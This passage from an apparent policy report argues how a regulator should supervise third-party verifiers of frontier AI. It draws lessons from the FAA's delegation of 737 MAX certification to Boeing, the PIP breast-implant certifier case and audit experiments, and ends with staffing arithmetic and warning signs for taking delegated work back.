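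The threefold figure comes from the model, and the experiment didn't compare the two methods directly. Gujarat's officials also knew the local factories. A new AI office would have little experience to guide its choices, so its advantage over a lottery would probably be smaller at first.

Random checks are still worth doing because they measure how reliable a verifier is overall. Officials who repeat only the findings they distrust will find many mistakes but won't learn how common mistakes are in the rest of the verifier's work, and they may never check a verifier they happen to like. A regulator with time to repeat the technical work behind ten findings a year might choose seven by judgement and three at random, and also check a much larger random sample of records.

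### How the FAA lost sight of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have rejected any part of Boeing's safety work on the 737 MAX, but it didn't understand one of the aircraft's new systems well enough to know that it should reject that part. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The system was MCAS, software that could move part of the tail to push the plane's nose down. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly while the pilots tried to counter it.

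American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who represent the agency while the company pays them. Boeing's representatives were therefore not third-party verifiers, and their conflict of interest was worse than an outside firm's would be. But the FAA had to supervise technical work done by others, as an AI regulator would.

#### What the FAA handed over

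*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA had intended delegation mainly for low-risk or well-understood designs.

At first, the FAA kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. A month later, it rejected a draft of the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

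By then, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful. In March 2016 it had redesigned the system to work at lower speeds and to move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing says it told regulators about the change many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. But an international review team found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the change. Information about MCAS had also reached the FAA in pieces, through groups that had little contact with one another.

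One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and the pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about this, and no rule required it to.

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. The office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives, more than 60 per engineer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

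#### Why following the process wasn't enough

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In a draft review after that crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances". A review that checked only whether the process was followed would therefore have passed an unsafe aircraft.

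A congressional majority's staff may have political reasons to criticise an agency, but the inspector general and the international team supported the committee's central point that the FAA had delegated too much for its own engineers to be able to judge the result.

The way the FAA used its engineers made this worse. The inspector general reported in 2015 that the engineers' findings about delegated work often concerned paperwork errors and other minor matters. Unions representing FAA staff warned in early 2017 that spot checks months or years after approval were unlikely to reveal unsafe features. An AI regulator should therefore do its most important repeat checks before a release, and choose them based on what could go wrong rather than how easy they are to do.

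A repeat test can also be unreliable if the company helps to run it. As part of recertifying the plane after the crashes, the FAA used simulator tests to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" these tests. A team repeating an AI verifier's work should set up its own test and run it without the developer's staff present.

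#### What Congress and the FAA changed

Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* in 2020. According to the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Title V ACSAA Section By Section*, the law bars the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until the agency has verified the assumptions about how people will respond to them. The law also makes the FAA responsible for approving and removing the individual employees who represent the agency.

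The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the law made it illegal to put undue pressure on these representatives and repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to make full use of delegation. If a legislature presses an agency to delegate as much as possible, as Congress had done, officials find it harder to take work back when they have doubts.

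The FAA kept delegating other work to Boeing, but it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished plane is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this work, and the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025).

After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality was comparable whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificates. It has let Boeing issue all of them since 20 July 2026 and continues its inspections and audits. In May 2025, it had already renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years.

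Alternating the work is a good way to test a verifier before trusting it, because the regulator can compare its own results with the verifier's. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, similar results could mean that both sides had missed the same faults, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. An AI regulator could improve on this by assigning similar checks at random and publishing how often its results differed from the verifier's.

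The task the FAA returned was also easier to delegate than the one that had gone wrong. Inspectors can compare a finished plane with an approved design, whereas the MAX failure was in approving the design itself. When it certified the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety and human factors.

### A certifier that never looked at the records

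The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a private certifier, had assessed the company's quality system under EU law. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

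A German patient who had her implants removed sued TÜV, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The Court left it to national law to determine when patients could claim damages from a careless certifier.

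Under the ruling, certifiers had to act on signs of trouble but had no general duty to look where those signs were most likely to be. The EU's newer rules for medical devices close much of this gap by requiring surprise audits at least once every five years.

A law on AI verifiers should specify these duties from the start. A developer could change a safeguard after an assessment, deliberately or by accident, as PIP did with its gel. Surprise checks of the records that show where classifiers are running would reveal such a change much sooner than another scheduled visit. The law should also say what a verifier must do when it sees something suspicious outside its assignment. If a team testing a biological safeguard learns that employees are using an untested model, it should already know whether it may tell the regulator.

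### The people a regulator has to keep

A regulator that leaves most of the assessment to others still needs enough specialists to understand the reports and repeat some of the work. For frontier AI, that means at least:

- people who have tested models themselves and can recognise careless prompting
- a biologist and a cybersecurity specialist who can explain why a finding matters and reproduce an attack
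- a security engineer who can read logs and check access controls
- an investigator who can compare records with what employees say
- lawyers who know what the regulator can order
- a named senior official who makes the decision and defends it

A regulator with only one person in each job would have nobody to do that job when the person left, so it should aim for two people in each technical field. Some of these staff need to be senior enough to tell a large company that its evidence is inadequate.

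These people also need time to supervise. The inspector general found that the FAA's engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's. A small AI office could avoid this by assigning some staff only to supervise verifiers. Those staff should still carry out at least one full assessment a year to keep up their skills.

The regulator could hire university teams to help repeat verifiers' tests, as in the first Gujarat experiment. It would also need secure computers and a legal right to use the developer's models directly. Without that right, it would need the developer's permission every time it wanted to check a verifier.

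### When to take work back

Regulators should decide in advance what would make them rely on a verifier less. Otherwise, they are likely to act only after a disaster, even when evidence of a problem has been building up for years. The table lists some signs to look for.

| Sign | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|
| Officials can't explain an important finding without the verifier's help | Stop relying on that type of finding until someone at the agency can |
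| Repeats find many mistakes, or mistakes that mostly favour developers | Repeat all the verifier's recent work |
| Reports list paperwork faults, while incidents reveal technical ones | Rewrite the assignment or give the technical work to another team |
| The verifier learns about major changes only after a release | Treat its findings on that model as expired and penalise the developer if it hid the change |
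| The verifier's staff report pressure to soften findings | Question them privately and consider replacing the verifier |
| A model has a new kind of ability or safeguard | Carry out the first assessments itself, or jointly with the verifier |
| The agency has agreed with every report for a year | Repeat a random sample from scratch |

The last two signs don't mean the verifier has done anything wrong. A new ability makes old experience less useful, and a year of agreement may mean only that the verifier is good. But the FAA also agreed with Boeing for a long time, so agreement alone doesn't prove that a verifier is good.

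The direction of a verifier's mistakes can reveal more than their number. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is. If they are as likely to make it look more dangerous as safer, the chance that all five of a verifier's mistakes favour the developer is 1 in 32, or about 3%. A regulator that saw five such mistakes should suspect leniency or a flawed method, even if they were a small share of the verifier's work.

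When there are few verifiers, taking back one type of work from a verifier is usually more practical than cancelling its licence. The FAA took back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for two types of aircraft while Boeing's representatives continued their other tasks. An AI regulator could likewise stop accepting a verifier's findings on cybersecurity but keep using its compliance reviews.

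### If a regulator can do all this, why use verifiers?

Whether a government able to supervise verifiers still needs them, which Weil doubts, depends on how much of their work it has to repeat.

Suppose a regulator needs 12 assessments a year, and each takes 100 person-weeks. If each specialist works 44 weeks a year, the regulator would need about 27 specialists to do all the assessments itself. If verifiers did them, the regulator might spend 10 person-weeks per assessment reading and questioning the report, and 20 repeating a fifth of the work. It would then need about eight specialists. But if it had to repeat two thirds of the work, it would need about 21, only six fewer than if it did everything itself.

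Weil is therefore largely right about a new system with few verifiers and no record of their reliability. In its first years, the government may need almost as many specialists as it would without verifiers, and the total cost to society will be higher because two teams do much of the same work. Savings come later, if the verifiers prove reliable enough for the regulator to repeat less of their work.

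Even a regulator with plenty of staff would also have reason to use verifiers, because different teams find different weaknesses. If two experienced teams work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw in a safeguard, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them finds it. Two teams with similar training and methods would do less well, but probably still better than one. A regulator can also benefit from verifiers who are better attackers than its own staff, since it only has to repeat the attacks they report.

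A regulator that can't find even eight specialists should use verifiers only to check records that an ordinary official can inspect and to report weaknesses they can demonstrate. If a verifier assured the regulator that a model was safe, the regulator would have no way to tell whether the verifier had been careful.
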